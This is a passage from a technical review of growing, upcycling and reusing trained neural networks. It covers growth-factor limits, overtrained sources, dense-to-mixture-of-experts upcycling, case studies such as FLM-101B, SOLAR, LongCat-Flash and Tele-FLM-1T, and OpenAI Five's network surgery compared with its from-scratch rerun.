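where $\alpha$ is the original exponent and $\theta$ a constant. Liew and Kato assumed the widening of the tree and did not derive it from how networks train, so the model shows only that a slowdown of this form is possible. The gradients are better evidence, although they too could be a symptom and not the cause.

### How far can a source grow?

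A developer with a fixed source model also has to decide how much larger the target should be. Mallik and colleagues looked for the largest growth factor at which a grown model still beats one trained from scratch. They fixed the target and its compute budget, grew it from sources of several sizes, and fitted a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of the growth factor, treating training from scratch as a growth factor of 1. As the growth factor rises, the fitted loss falls and then climbs, and the limit is the growth factor at which it returns to the from-scratch loss.

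The table shows the results for a target model with 287 million parameters. The models trained for 20 tokens per parameter, so the first two rows were measured during the run. The ± figures show how much the estimates varied when the researchers refitted the curve to resampled data.

| Tokens per parameter so far | Best factor, shrink-zero-perturb | Limit, shrink-zero-perturb | Limit, Net2Net |
|---|---|---|---|
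| 3.3 | 3.5 | 12.0 ± 0.5 | 7.6 |
| 10.5 | 2.6 | 6.6 ± 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 4.2 ± 2.2 | 1.0 (no benefit) |

A source a tenth of the target's size still looks useful early in the run, but by the end the limit has fallen to about 4. The last row matters most because only there had the models finished their learning-rate decay. It is also the least certain, and the limit there could plausibly be as low as 2. For a smaller target of 135 million parameters, the final limit was about 4.5, with much less uncertainty. Mallik and colleagues therefore recommend a growth factor of 2 for anyone who can do only one run.

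The exact best growth factor is less certain than the existence of a limit. The researchers tested few factors close to 1, and fitting a parabola forces the curve to have a minimum somewhere. They also point out that treating a factor of 1 as a random start is inconsistent, because a developer could reuse a model already the target's size, which might work better than growing a slightly smaller one.

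Mallik and colleagues suggest that at small growth factors, the smaller model's weights start the larger model near a good solution. As the factor rises, the inherited weights make up less of the network, and the starting point looks more like a random one. That alone would explain why the benefit disappears. They propose that large growth steps end up worse than a random start because the inherited structure holds the network near a poor solution. In their measurements of the weights, models grown by larger factors behaved more like from-scratch ones during training, which supports the first explanation.

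### How long can the target train?

The gains in these experiments were largest below 20 tokens per parameter. To find where the gains end at a growth factor of about 2, Mallik and colleagues fitted Hoffmann's loss formula separately to the grown and from-scratch models, then compared the fits across model sizes and token budgets. For a model of fixed size, growing compared less well with training from scratch as the number of tokens per parameter rose. According to the fits, shrink-zero-perturb beats training from scratch over a much wider range of model sizes and token budgets than Net2Net, which does so in only a small region.

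The fits match their data very closely, but that data only goes up to 30 tokens per parameter, and the fits are unlikely to hold far beyond it. They put the lowest loss any model could reach at 1.278 for grown models and 1.395 for from-scratch models. This minimum is supposed to depend only on the text, and both kinds of model trained on the same text, so the two values should match. The difference hardly matters at 20 tokens per parameter, but at several hundred it would dominate the comparison.

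Together with Liew and Kato's results, this makes a budget of 20 tokens per parameter a reasonable warning threshold, though not a firm limit. Both teams worked with models of about a billion parameters or fewer, and the most successful long run, by Du and colleagues, went far beyond that threshold.

### Sources trained far past the optimum

Many released models have trained for much longer than any source in these growth experiments, and work on fine-tuning gives another reason to be wary of them. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of instruction tuning to copies of OLMo-1B, an open language model, from different points in its pretraining. More pretraining always made the model better before the tuning, but afterwards the copy with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3% lower on a test of following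 instructions than the copy with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on several standard tests. Overall, the 3-trillion-token copy was no better than one with 1.5 trillion.

OLMo-7B showed no such drop when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so OLMo-7B may not have trained for long enough to show one.

The OLMo copies came from a single run and so had different final learning rates, which could have affected the result. To rule this out, Springer and colleagues trained small models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and completed the learning-rate decay for each one. They then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. At first the gains from pretraining outweighed this growing fragility, but eventually the loss of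 the noised models began to rise. The rise began earlier when more noise was added. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

Growth disturbs a model's weights too, sometimes drastically, so an overtrained source might lose more in the growth step than a lightly trained one. But growth is followed by billions of tokens of further pretraining, which can repair damage that a short fine-tuning run can't. The larger gradients that Liew and Kato measured are consistent with overtrained weights being sensitive, but they don't show that this sensitivity causes the slower learning.

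A developer of frontier models would probably face all the conditions unfavourable to reuse at once. If it doubled the size of Llama 3 8B, which was already heavily overtrained, and trained the new model on another 15 trillion tokens, that would be more than 900 tokens per parameter, about thirty times the most that Mallik and colleagues used. The long training of both the source and the target would favour starting from scratch.

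The largest experiment described so far tests only the first of these conditions. In it, Wang, Ding and colleagues grew a 17-billion-parameter model that had trained on almost 300 tokens per active parameter. But the grown model trained on only about 86 tokens per active parameter after the first growth step and 18 after the second, so the from-scratch model it beat had little time to catch up.

It is also unclear whether shrinking the weights would help with a heavily trained source. Liew and Kato measured the slowdown for stacking and function-preserving widening, but not for shrink-zero-perturb. Mallik and colleagues used shrink-zero-perturb but did not study how its benefit changes with how long the source was trained. Shrinking the weights restored accuracy in small image classifiers, and it might also restore the learning speed of a language model trained on trillions of tokens, or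 it might erase much of the useful learning in that model.

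## Can a dense model be turned into a mixture of experts?

Widening or deepening a model increases the computation needed for every token. A mixture of experts avoids most of this increase because it uses only some of its weights for each token. A developer can build one from a trained dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, by copying part of each layer several times and then training further. Researchers call this upcycling. The upcycled model starts well ahead of one trained from scratch, but in tests on language models the from-scratch model eventually caught up, sometimes well before it had used as much compute as the original dense model's training.

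### How experts save compute

Besides its attention part, each transformer layer has a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In a mixture of experts, several feed-forward blocks, the experts, take the place of one. A small router scores the experts for each token, only the few with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{chosen}} p_i\,E_i(x).$$

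Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $p_i$ is the router's weight for it.

*Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025) uses dense models in which a layer of width $d$ has about $4d^2$ attention weights and $12d^2$ feed-forward weights, or $16d^2$ in all. With eight experts, the layer has $4d^2 + 8 \times 12d^2 = 100d^2$ weights, about six times as many. If the router picks two experts per token, $28d^2$ weights are active, so each token takes 1.75 times as much computation. The largest dense model had 1.1 billion parameters, and the mixture of experts built from it had 6.8 billion, about 1.9 billion of them active.

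The inactive weights are still useful. *OLMoE* (2024), a report on an open mixture of experts, compares a dense model of 1.3 billion parameters with a mixture that has 1.3 billion active parameters and 6.9 billion in total. The mixture reached the dense model's final performance with about a third of the tokens. This took about half the time rather than a third, because the extra weights take up memory and each GPU processed 23,600 tokens a second instead of 37,500.

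### From one block to many

Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Upcycling*, set out the basic recipe, which later teams adjusted:

1. Copy the attention layers, normalisation steps and token tables unchanged.
2. Copy each feed-forward block into every expert of the new layer. Komatsuzaki's team did this in half of the layers, Liew's in all of them.
3. Add a router with random weights, since the dense model has none to copy.
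4. Rescale the experts' outputs if the router's weights don't add up to one.
5. Continue pretraining, usually with a small penalty that stops the router from sending most tokens to the same few experts.

The fourth step matters because the experts start out identical. Whichever ones the router picks, the layer's output is the old block's output multiplied by the sum of the chosen experts' weights. If an untrained router gives each of eight experts a probability of one eighth and picks two, their weights add up to a quarter, so the layer's output shrinks to a quarter of its proper size. One remedy is to choose the two experts first and then calculate probabilities for those two alone. These probabilities add up to one, so the growth step is function-preserving.

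In *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (2024), He, Khattar and colleagues at Nvidia got better results by calculating the probabilities over all the experts and enlarging the copied weights to compensate. They think this preserves information in the absolute size of the router's scores. In a 15-billion-parameter model with eight experts, one of them active, enlarging the weights reduced training loss by 1.5% compared with leaving them unscaled.

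Many newer models use a larger number of smaller experts, which complicates the copying. A feed-forward block's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so a developer can cut the block into slices whose outputs add up to the original. Ethan He and colleagues cut each block into eight slices and copied each slice eight times, making 64 experts, of which the router picks eight. But a router with random starting weights could pick two copies of one slice and none of another. To prevent this, they grouped the copies of each slice together and gave every group the same starting router weights. If copy 3 scores highest in one group, it scores highest in all of them, so the router picks exactly one copy of every slice.

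With probabilities of about 1/64 each, the output is 64 times too small. The 15-billion-parameter model squares the positive signals between the block's two matrices, so multiplying both matrices by 4 multiplies the output by $4^2 \times 4 = 64$. In tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, 4 was also the best of the scaling factors tried.

### Why identical experts are a problem

A mixture of experts is worth training only if its experts come to do different things, and identical copies give the router nothing to choose between. With two chosen experts and router weights $p$ and $1-p$,

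$$p\,E(x) + (1-p)\,E(x) = E(x),$$

so changing $p$ has no effect on the prediction. The router gets no useful signal from the language-modelling loss until the experts differ. They do drift apart, because each one trains on different tokens. That makes the problem milder than the symmetry lock in a widened network, where both copies receive the same gradients.

How far the experts drift from the original block depends on the learning rate. He and colleagues upcycled a 2-billion-parameter model, first keeping the low learning rate from the end of its pretraining. The loss started low but soon stopped improving, and the experts stayed almost identical to the original block. Their cosine similarity to it, which measures how closely two sets of weights point in the same direction, was close to 1. When the researchers raised the rate back towards its earlier peak, the similarity fell to between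 0.6 and 0.7 and the final loss was lower. The number of copies may matter too. On the 15-billion-parameter model, 256 small experts did slightly worse than 64, perhaps because it is hard to make so many copies differ.

A more direct approach is to make the experts differ from the start. Drop-Upcycling, a 2025 method, re-initialises part of each expert with random weights and keeps the rest of what it inherited. This is meant to preserve some of the head start while leaving each expert room to specialise, but the random part has to be trained again. *SPRI* (2026) warns that unstructured changes of this kind can disrupt what the dense model learned, especially when the developer can't do much further pretraining. It instead creates the differences between experts from components of the dense model's own weight matrices.

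The evidence for randomising is weak so far. Adding noise to the copies brought no benefit in *OLMoE*'s tests or in preliminary tests by Liew's team. Liew's team also tried re-initialising half of the expert weights, a technique taken from Alibaba's Qwen2 models, and saw no improvement at 2 billion parameters. None of these tests used Drop-Upcycling itself, and a benefit that depends on specialisation might need a longer training run to appear.

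Experts can also be made different without adding noise. In *Mamoda2.5* (2026), a model for images and video, each of the 128 experts is built from a different random selection of 1,024 of the 14,336 neurons in the original feed-forward block, so each neuron appears in about nine experts on average. Another method, Branch-Train-MiX, trains several copies of the dense model on different kinds of text and then uses their feed-forward blocks as the experts. According to *Sparse Upcycling: Inference Inefficient Finetuning* (2024), Branch-Train-MiX trains more efficiently than plain copying, but the advantage shrinks in longer runs.

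### What upcycling gains over more dense training

The simplest alternative to upcycling a dense model is to keep training it. Komatsuzaki and colleagues compared the two on image classifiers and on Google's T5. To gain one percentage point on an image test, a classifier needed 13% more training time if upcycled and 58% more if kept dense. After about 50% extra training, upcycled T5 models in two sizes beat their dense counterparts by 1.5 to 2 points on SuperGLUE. They also beat T5 models that the team had deepened by repeating layers until each step took about as long as in the upcycled models. This suggests that copied weights can be more useful as experts than as extra layers.

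In a much larger test, Ethan He and colleagues at Nvidia started from Nemotron-4 15B, a dense model trained on 8 trillion tokens, and trained three versions of it on another trillion.

| Version | Compute per token | Validation loss | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Same as before | 1.377 | 65.3 |
| 64 small experts, 8 active | About the same | 1.320 | 66.2 |
| 8 full-sized experts, 2 active | Higher | 1.306 | 67.6 |

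The MMLU score of 67.6 in the paper's abstract came from a model that used more compute than the dense one. At equal compute, the mixture of experts scored 0.9 points higher on MMLU than the dense model and had a 4% lower loss. The gap in MMLU scores was sensitive to the training data, so the loss is probably the better evidence.

Testing whether reusing the weights was worthwhile requires a comparison with a mixture of experts trained from scratch. Beating further dense training isn't enough, because a mixture learns more efficiently than a dense model even from random weights. He et al. made the from-scratch comparison only at 2 billion parameters, using about a tenth as many tokens as the source model was trained on. Upcycling won easily, as one would expect when the from-scratch model had so little training in which to catch up.

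### When the from-scratch model catches up

In Komatsuzaki's T5 experiment, a mixture trained from scratch needed about 120% of the dense source model's training compute to catch up with the upcycled one. *OLMoE* reports that this happened much sooner. It compared two mixtures of the same design, with eight experts and two active. One was upcycled from a 1-billion-parameter model that had trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the other started from random weights. The from-scratch model caught up after about 500 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the source, and was ahead at 600 billion. Each token took more compute than in the source's training, though, because two experts were active.

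*OLMoE* suggests several reasons for the difference. Komatsuzaki's models had a different structure, and in part of each model the experts chose their tokens instead of the tokens choosing their experts. The dense model that *OLMoE* upcycled was also heavily overtrained, at about 2,000 tokens per parameter, and its weights may have been so settled in a good dense solution that the experts could explore little beyond it. Upcycling also ties the new model to old design decisions. This dense model lacked a normalisation step, and its random starting weights were drawn in a way that made training less stable, which can't be changed afterwards. Since the developers planned to train on 5 trillion tokens, they started OLMoE from scratch.

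Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-MoE*, compared upcycling with training from scratch at two training budgets. They trained a dense model with 0.3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, then upcycled both the final model and a copy saved at 100 billion tokens into mixtures of eight experts. After 100 billion tokens of mixture training, a from-scratch mixture performed about as well as the one grown from the earlier copy. Both beat the one grown from the final model, but that run used a very low learning rate. After 300 billion tokens, the from-scratch mixture beat every upcycled one, including one grown from the final model and trained at a higher learning rate.

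A mixture of this kind takes roughly twice as many GPU-hours per token as the dense model, so Wei and colleagues put the two budgets at two thirds of the source's cost and twice its cost. Their rule of thumb follows from this:

- Upcycle when the budget for the mixture is much smaller than what the dense model cost.
- Start from scratch when the budget is at least twice what the dense model cost.
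- Start from scratch when no dense model exists yet.

The rule leaves a wide gap between "much smaller" and "twice", and it rests on a single small model. Liew and colleagues tried to replace it with a formula, fitted to dense sources of 15 million to 1 billion parameters with eight experts, two of them active:

$$L = A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-\alpha_2 + \alpha_3 \ln D_1} + B\,N_1^{-\beta} + E.$$

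$D_1$ is the number of tokens used to train the dense source, $D_2$ is the number used after upcycling, and $N_1$ is the source's parameter count. The first term has the same form as the law Liew and Kato later found for stacking and widening, so training the source for longer again gives the upcycled model a better start but slower progress. Liew's team suspects that copies of a well-trained block are already close to the best dense solution and therefore specialise less easily.

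According to the fitted coefficients, training on ten times as much text lowers the token-dependent part of the loss by 31% for a mixture trained from scratch, but by only 14% for one upcycled from a dense model that had been trained on 10 billion tokens.

To find where the from-scratch run wins, Liew and colleagues compared a mixture trained from scratch on $D$ tokens with one upcycled from a source trained on $D$ tokens and then trained on $D$ more. The two are equal at

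$$D^* \approx 4\,n^{-0.7\,+\,0.04\log n} \text{ billion tokens,}$$

where $n$ is the source's size in billions of parameters. Beyond that point, starting from scratch gives the lower loss. For a 1-billion-parameter source $D^*$ is 4 billion tokens, and for 7 billion parameters it is a little over 1 billion. Nobody would stop training a model of either size so early. In practice, then, the formula predicts that a from-scratch mixture wins whenever it can train on as many tokens as the dense source did, even with the source's training free of charge. The 7-billion figure is an extrapolation, since the largest source had 1 billion parameters.

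Upcycling still beats training from scratch when the source has trained for much longer than the target will. For a 1-billion-parameter source trained on 74 billion tokens, the law predicts that a from-scratch model would catch up with the upcycled one at about 38 billion tokens. The two loss curves are nearly parallel there, so from about 23 billion to 70 billion tokens the predicted gap stays within 0.015, the law's typical error on models left out of the fit. The law is less useful for heavily overtrained sources. For the *OLMoE* test, it wrongly predicts, by a narrow margin, that the from-scratch model would never have caught up.

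| Study | Dense source | From-scratch mixture catches up after |
|---|---|---|
| Komatsuzaki and colleagues | T5-Base | About 120% of the source's compute |
| Wei and colleagues | 0.3 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | Somewhere below twice the source's cost |
| *OLMoE* | 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 500 billion tokens, a quarter of the source's |
| Liew and colleagues (from the fitted law) | 1 billion parameters, 74 billion tokens | About 38 billion tokens, half of the source's |

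All four comparisons leave out the compute used to train the original dense model. When Liew and colleagues included it, even the best split of compute between dense and upcycled training did worse than training either kind of model from scratch. Wei and colleagues also advise against training a dense model just to upcycle it. Stacking did better, saving total compute in several of the earlier studies.

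### Which released models began as dense ones?

Several models from 2024 were made by turning a dense model into a mixture of experts, which is called upcycling. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, built Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which has 14.3 billion parameters with 2.7 billion active, from its dense Qwen-1.8B. Qwen claimed in its announcement that the model matches the dense Qwen1.5-7B at a 75% lower training cost. That figure combines the benefit of upcycling with the benefit of using experts, and the second was large by itself in *OLMoE*'s comparison. Skywork-MoE, with 146 billion parameters and 22 billion active, started from the dense Skywork-13B. *OLMoE* also lists MiniCPM, Qwen2 and, reportedly, Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, as upcycled models.

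It is less clear whether DeepSeek used upcycling. He et al. name the company among those that did, but *OLMoE* notes that DeepSeek reported the spread of the random numbers used to initialise DeepSeek-V2, which suggests that the model was trained from scratch.

Developers still used the technique in 2026. *Marco-MoE* (2026) describes a family of open multilingual models that start from slices of a dense model's feed-forward blocks, and *Mamoda2.5* starts from a dense video model with 5 billion parameters. Nvidia's training library supports upcycling into small experts as a standard feature, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026).

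These examples don't establish what developers of the leading open models do, and the size of recent training runs gives them a reason to start from scratch. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, trained on 17 trillion tokens. By the rule in *Skywork-MoE*, upcycling would be worth considering for a run of that size only if training the dense source had taken more than half as much compute. For a source with 13 billion parameters, that means more than 8.5 trillion tokens. This compute comparison doesn't establish how Arcee set Trinity's starting weights.

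## Have developers used growth in large training runs?

A handful of developers have grown large models and published their methods. The cases here date from 2021 to 2025, and the models range from 9 billion to more than a trillion parameters. Only the earliest project reported comparing its largest grown model with a from-scratch model of the same size, so the later projects are better evidence of whether growth is feasible at scale than of how much it saves.

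### DeepMind's trials alongside Gopher

DeepMind trained the 280-billion-parameter Gopher in late 2020. Its report, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), also covers attempts to grow smaller models. The researchers wanted a grown model to be no worse than one trained from scratch after 300 billion tokens, which is a stricter test than faster improvement early in training.

| Source | Target | Change | Compared with training from scratch |
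|---|---|---|---|
| 417 million | Over 3 times larger | Larger network | Still better at the end |
| 1.4 billion | 4.6 billion | 1.5 times the layers, 1.5 times the width | Ahead only for about the first third of training |
| 3 billion | 7.1 billion | 1.5 times the layers, 1.25 times the width | Slightly worse at the end |
| 4.5 billion | 9 billion | Each layer repeated next to itself | As good with about 40% less compute |

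The gains shrank as the models got larger, except when growth came mainly from added layers. For widening, the best method copied existing weights and added a little noise. Filling the new positions with random numbers or values close to zero gave worse results than starting from scratch, and the trained network never properly combined the new weights with the old ones. Mallik and colleagues later found, similarly, that padding a model with zeros and adding noise didn't reliably keep up with training from scratch until they also shrank the inherited weights.

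The 40% saving leaves out the compute used to train the 4.5-billion-parameter source model. If that model was also trained on 300 billion tokens, its training took half as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter model from scratch. The two stages together would have used 10% more compute than training from scratch.

### FLM-101B

In *FLM-101B*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2023) at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence set out to train a 101-billion-parameter model for $100,000. They used 192 GPUs and grew the model twice with a version of Masked Structural Growth, which preserves the smaller model's function and phases in the new parts.

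| Parameters | Tokens | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 16 billion | 245 billion | 9.6 |
| 51 billion | 40 billion | 5.4 |
| 101 billion | 27 billion | 6.5 |

The loss fell faster after each of the two growth steps, and neither made training diverge. The whole run took 21.5 days, compared with an estimated 76.7 days for training from scratch, which gives the claimed saving of 72%.

That estimate is the time the full-sized model would have needed to train on all 312 billion tokens at its measured speed. It assumes that the 16-billion-parameter model learns as much from each token as the 101-billion-parameter one would. The 72% therefore describes the training schedule and doesn't show how much compute was saved by growing the model to reach a given level of performance. Li and colleagues considered a from-scratch run at this size impractical.

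The FLM-101B run used about $5.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, that budget would suit a model with 21 billion parameters trained on about 420 billion tokens. Li and colleagues estimate that Meta's first Llama 7B used slightly less compute. It averaged 49.7 on four standard tests, compared with 43.9 for FLM-101B. The comparison is a little unfair, because nearly half of FLM-101B's training text was Chinese and the tests were in English. Li and colleagues also think Llama had a better design and better data. Even so, a developer with this budget would probably have got a better model by training a much smaller one.

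### SOLAR 10.7B

The South Korean company Upstage grew a model that another developer had already trained. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, made two copies of Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers. They removed the last eight layers from the first copy and the first eight from the second, then joined the two. The resulting 48-layer model consists of Mistral 7B's layers 1 to 24 followed by its layers 9 to 32.

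Ordinary stacking would have placed layer 1 after layer 32. In SOLAR, layer 9 follows layer 24, so the break in layer order is about half as large. Kim and colleagues expected further pretraining to repair a smaller break more quickly. Their expectation fits the later finding by Wang, Ding and colleagues that interposition, which avoids the break, suits well-trained source models better than stacking does. The enlarged model was worse than Mistral 7B at first but recovered quickly as it trained.

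SOLAR averaged 66.0 on six tests, compared with 61.0 for Mistral 7B. Nearly 60% of that gain came from GSM8K, a set of math word problems, on which the score rose from 37.8 to 55.5. Kim and colleagues compared SOLAR with other released models, but not with a copy of Mistral 7B trained further on the same text, so their results don't show how much the added layers contributed. The new text alone might explain much of the improvement. They would also have needed a 10.7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch to measure how much training was saved by reusing Mistral 7B's weights.

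They removed eight layers from each copy mainly because of hardware limits, and further pretraining cost too much for them to test other numbers. The recipe is easy to reuse. For example, *XMainframe* (2024) describes using it to grow DeepSeek-Coder 7B from 30 layers to 48 to make a model for mainframe software.

### Tele-FLM-1T

Several members of the FLM-101B team then worked with the state-owned operator China Telecom on a model with over a trillion parameters. According to *52B to 1T* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024), they trained a 53-billion-parameter model on about 2 trillion tokens, grew it to 102 billion parameters and trained it on 300 billion more tokens. They then grew it more than tenfold, to 1,084 billion parameters. Mallik and colleagues put the useful limit at about fourfold growth, but they tested only widening, and in much smaller models.

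The trillion-parameter model then trained on only 15.7 billion tokens, or one token for every 69 parameters. Li and colleagues report that it recovered what the smaller model had learned and that its loss fell faster after each growth step. They lacked the resources for a from-scratch comparison or a full set of benchmark tests, and they don't claim a percentage saving. Such figures mean little unless someone checks the quality of the resulting model. The method used for FLM-101B would put the saving here at 94%, even though the final model had hardly trained at full size.

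Their account is more useful for its practical detail. They found that which layers they copied strongly affected later training, so they preferred layers that changed their input least and copied no layer more than twice. They phased in the new parts over a set number of steps. Too few steps could make the loss fluctuate, and too many could slow its fall.

They also kept the learning rate low, starting the trillion-parameter stage at about a fifty-fifth of the first stage's starting rate. A low rate helps preserve the model's existing abilities, but it may also have kept the new weights from changing much. Ethan He and colleagues saw this in upcycling, where experts trained at a low rate hardly changed.

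### LongCat-Flash

The clearest example of growth in a major training run comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. In September 2025 it released LongCat-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 560 billion parameters, of which an average of 27 billion are active for each token. Meituan trained it on more than 20 trillion tokens in 30 days, using tens of thousands of chips.

According to *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the developers first trained a 14-layer model from random weights on tens of billions of tokens, then stacked its layers to make the full 28-layer model. They kept the training state, including the position in the data and in the learning-rate schedule, so the larger model continued the same run.

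The direct saving from this step was tiny. "Tens of billions" could mean anything from about 10 billion to 90 billion tokens, which is 0.05% to 0.45% of 20 trillion. A model with half the layers needs about half the compute per token, so the share of total compute saved before growth was

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{D_{\text{before}}}{D_{\text{total}}} \approx 0.025\% \text{ to } 0.225\%.$$

In a 30-day run, that is between 11 minutes and an hour and a half or so.

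Meituan grew the model mainly because it expected the larger network to learn better afterwards. In its experiments, the loss rose immediately after stacking, then fell faster than in models trained from random weights and ended up lower. The comparison it reports used a smaller mixture-of-experts model with 6 billion active parameters. Meituan suggests this happens because small models reach good weights sooner, and because growth may make the weights less likely to collapse into less useful patterns. There is no direct evidence yet for either explanation.

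The timing is consistent with earlier research. Du and colleagues' formula gives a recommended source training length of about 13 billion tokens if one counts only LongCat-Flash's active parameters, or about 180 billion if one counts all of them. The formula comes from dense models, so it isn't clear which count to use. Meituan also warns that training the source for too long can make the target learn less from each token, much as Liew and Kato found. For a source trained this lightly, choosing stacking over interposition shouldn't matter much.

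It is harder to judge whether the advantage lasted through the full run. LongCat-Flash trained on about 740 tokens per active parameter, and in several smaller experiments the benefit of growth faded long before that. If LongCat-Flash saved 24%, as Du's 410-million-parameter model did with even more tokens per parameter, a from-scratch run would have needed about 39 days to reach the same loss. That saving would be far larger than the hour or so saved directly, but to measure it Meituan would have had to train the 560-billion-parameter model a second time, from scratch.

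Meituan also trained the 14-layer source as the opening stage of the run, rather than reusing a finished model, and more than 99.5% of the training tokens came after growth. Stacking may have made the long run more productive, but the company still had to do it.

### Why don't more developers grow their models?

There are probably more cases than these five. In work from 2026, for example, Wang, Ding and colleagues grew a mixture of experts to 70 billion parameters, and some developers still upcycle dense models. But growth is far from standard practice. Mallik and colleagues attribute this to growth rules that depend on the model's architecture, uncertainty about how far a model can usefully grow, and the work of finding new training settings. Developers also have to consider the risk that growth could spoil an expensive run.

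Complicated rules better explain why developers would avoid widening a model than why they would avoid stacking its layers. LongCat-Flash has an unusual layer design, with two attention blocks and a shortcut around part of the layer, but Meituan could still copy each layer whole. Upstage chose its method partly because the enlarged model works with ordinary training software. Growing a model during a large run does take some extra engineering. The FLM-101B team had to rebuild the saved model at its new size and reload it for each stage, and had to spread each copy of the model over more GPUs, from 2 at the start to 16 at the end. DeepMind concluded that the methods it had tried for training and using its models more efficiently brought small gains at best and required considerable extra code or operational work.

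Tuning may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Mallik and colleagues tuned the settings of small networks at a width of 48, then used the μP rules to adjust them for larger networks. The results were close to the best they found by searching separately at each size, for both grown models and models trained from scratch. Meituan already chooses its settings on a model an eighth as wide as the full-size model. Growth adds decisions that these rules don't cover, such as when to grow and which layers to copy. For Tele-FLM-1T, Li and colleagues found that only some lessons from small models helped at a trillion parameters.

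The lack of evidence at full size looks like the bigger problem. A developer can test growth cheaply on small models, but the gains there depend on the growth factor and the length of training, and both are hard to extrapolate. A fair test at full size costs as much as the run it is meant to improve, and stopping it early could give the wrong answer. DeepMind's grown model with 4.6 billion parameters was ahead for about a third of its training and then fell behind. In a run as long as LongCat-Flash's, a similar reversal would come around day 10, after the developer had spent a third of the budget.

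Growing the model early in training reduces part of this risk. If LongCat-Flash had failed as soon as Meituan stacked it, the company would have lost less than two hours of training. It is harder to guard against a model that trains normally but ends up slightly worse, because the developer can't detect the shortfall without a from-scratch run for comparison. A team with one chance to train its next flagship model has good reason to prefer a method whose results it can predict.

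The evidence above covers only developers that publish their methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about how they train their current models, so they may use growth without having reported it. If one of them had found a reliable way to save a third of a training run, it would have a strong commercial reason not to publish it.

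## Can one model be improved again and again without a restart?

Developers usually grow a model once or twice, but some keep changing a single trained model for months or years, with new inputs, new text or further post-training. Each change then requires only the extra training. But the effects of early decisions may stay in the weights and leave the model worse than one trained from scratch with everything the developer has learned since. OpenAI saw both the savings and the drawback with a game-playing agent in 2018 and 2019.

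### Ten months of surgery on one agent

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Copies of one network controlled all five heroes on a team, and the network was trained by reinforcement learning, mostly in games against itself. In April 2019 it beat the world champions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a training run that lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. During the run, the game's publisher released versions with new items and rules, and the team kept changing the network and gave the agent more information and more actions to choose from. OpenAI put the agent's total experience at about 45,000 years of play.

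Something changed about every two weeks, far too often to train a new agent each time. The team edited the weights instead, which they called surgery, so that the agent played as well after a change as before it. When they added neurons inside the network, they gave them random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, one of the function-preserving methods for widening. When they added an input, such as the time until certain monsters appear, they extended the matrix that reads the inputs with zeros:

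$$\hat{W} = [\,W \;\; 0\,].$$

The new number had no effect on play at first, and its weights moved away from zero only if it proved useful.

The largest operation, on 26 August 2018, doubled the width of the network's memory, a layer whose output feeds back into it at the next moment of the game. This increased the agent's parameters 3.6-fold, from 44 million to 157 million. The feedback ruled out an exact method. Random weights of normal size would have disturbed the old memory, and zeros would have left the new units permanently identical. The team used small random weights, making them as large as they could without noticeably lowering the agent's skill rating.

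Changes to what the agent could do had to be made more slowly. At first, a hand-written rule decided when a dead hero should pay to return to the game. When the network took over this decision, it made worse choices than the rule had, and the agent began adapting its whole strategy to those choices. The team learned to raise the share of training games that used such a change gradually from 0% to 100%, and to go back and try more slowly if skill fell. They also kept the learning rate at zero for several hours after each operation, while Adam's running averages adjusted to the new network.

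Surgery could also correct an early design choice. In one version, the same output determined where a hero walked and where it placed a ward, an item that reveals part of the map. According to OpenAI's account of an early public test, the agent often dropped wards in the direction it was walking, so the team split the output into two copies with the same starting weights. Removing parts was much harder because a network usually computes something different without them, so the team left obsolete inputs in place and fed them constant values.

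The method let the team move the agent to a new version of the game eight days before the championship match. Berner and colleagues say this would have been impossible if they had needed to restart training.

### The restart that beat it

After the match, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights, using the final network architecture and game version from the start. The table gives compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day at $10^{15}$ operations a second, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP.

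| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training period | 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 | 18 May to 12 July 2019 |
| Compute | 770 ± 50 at the championship match, 820 ± 50 at the end | 150 ± 5 |
| Surgeries | More than 20 | None |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

(The paper's main text has Rerun ending on 12 June, but the July date in its appendix fits the two months that it says Rerun took.)

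Rerun became stronger than OpenAI Five with about a fifth of the compute, and it was still improving when the team stopped it, whereas OpenAI Five had levelled off. This is some evidence against carrying one set of weights forward indefinitely, but the two runs also differed in other ways. Rerun benefited from what the team had learned over ten months about the network and the training settings. OpenAI Five spent those months training on older versions of the game, with a small network at first, and trying settings that the team sometimes reversed. Its long training may also have slowed its later learning, as heavy training does to some source models, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the other differences.

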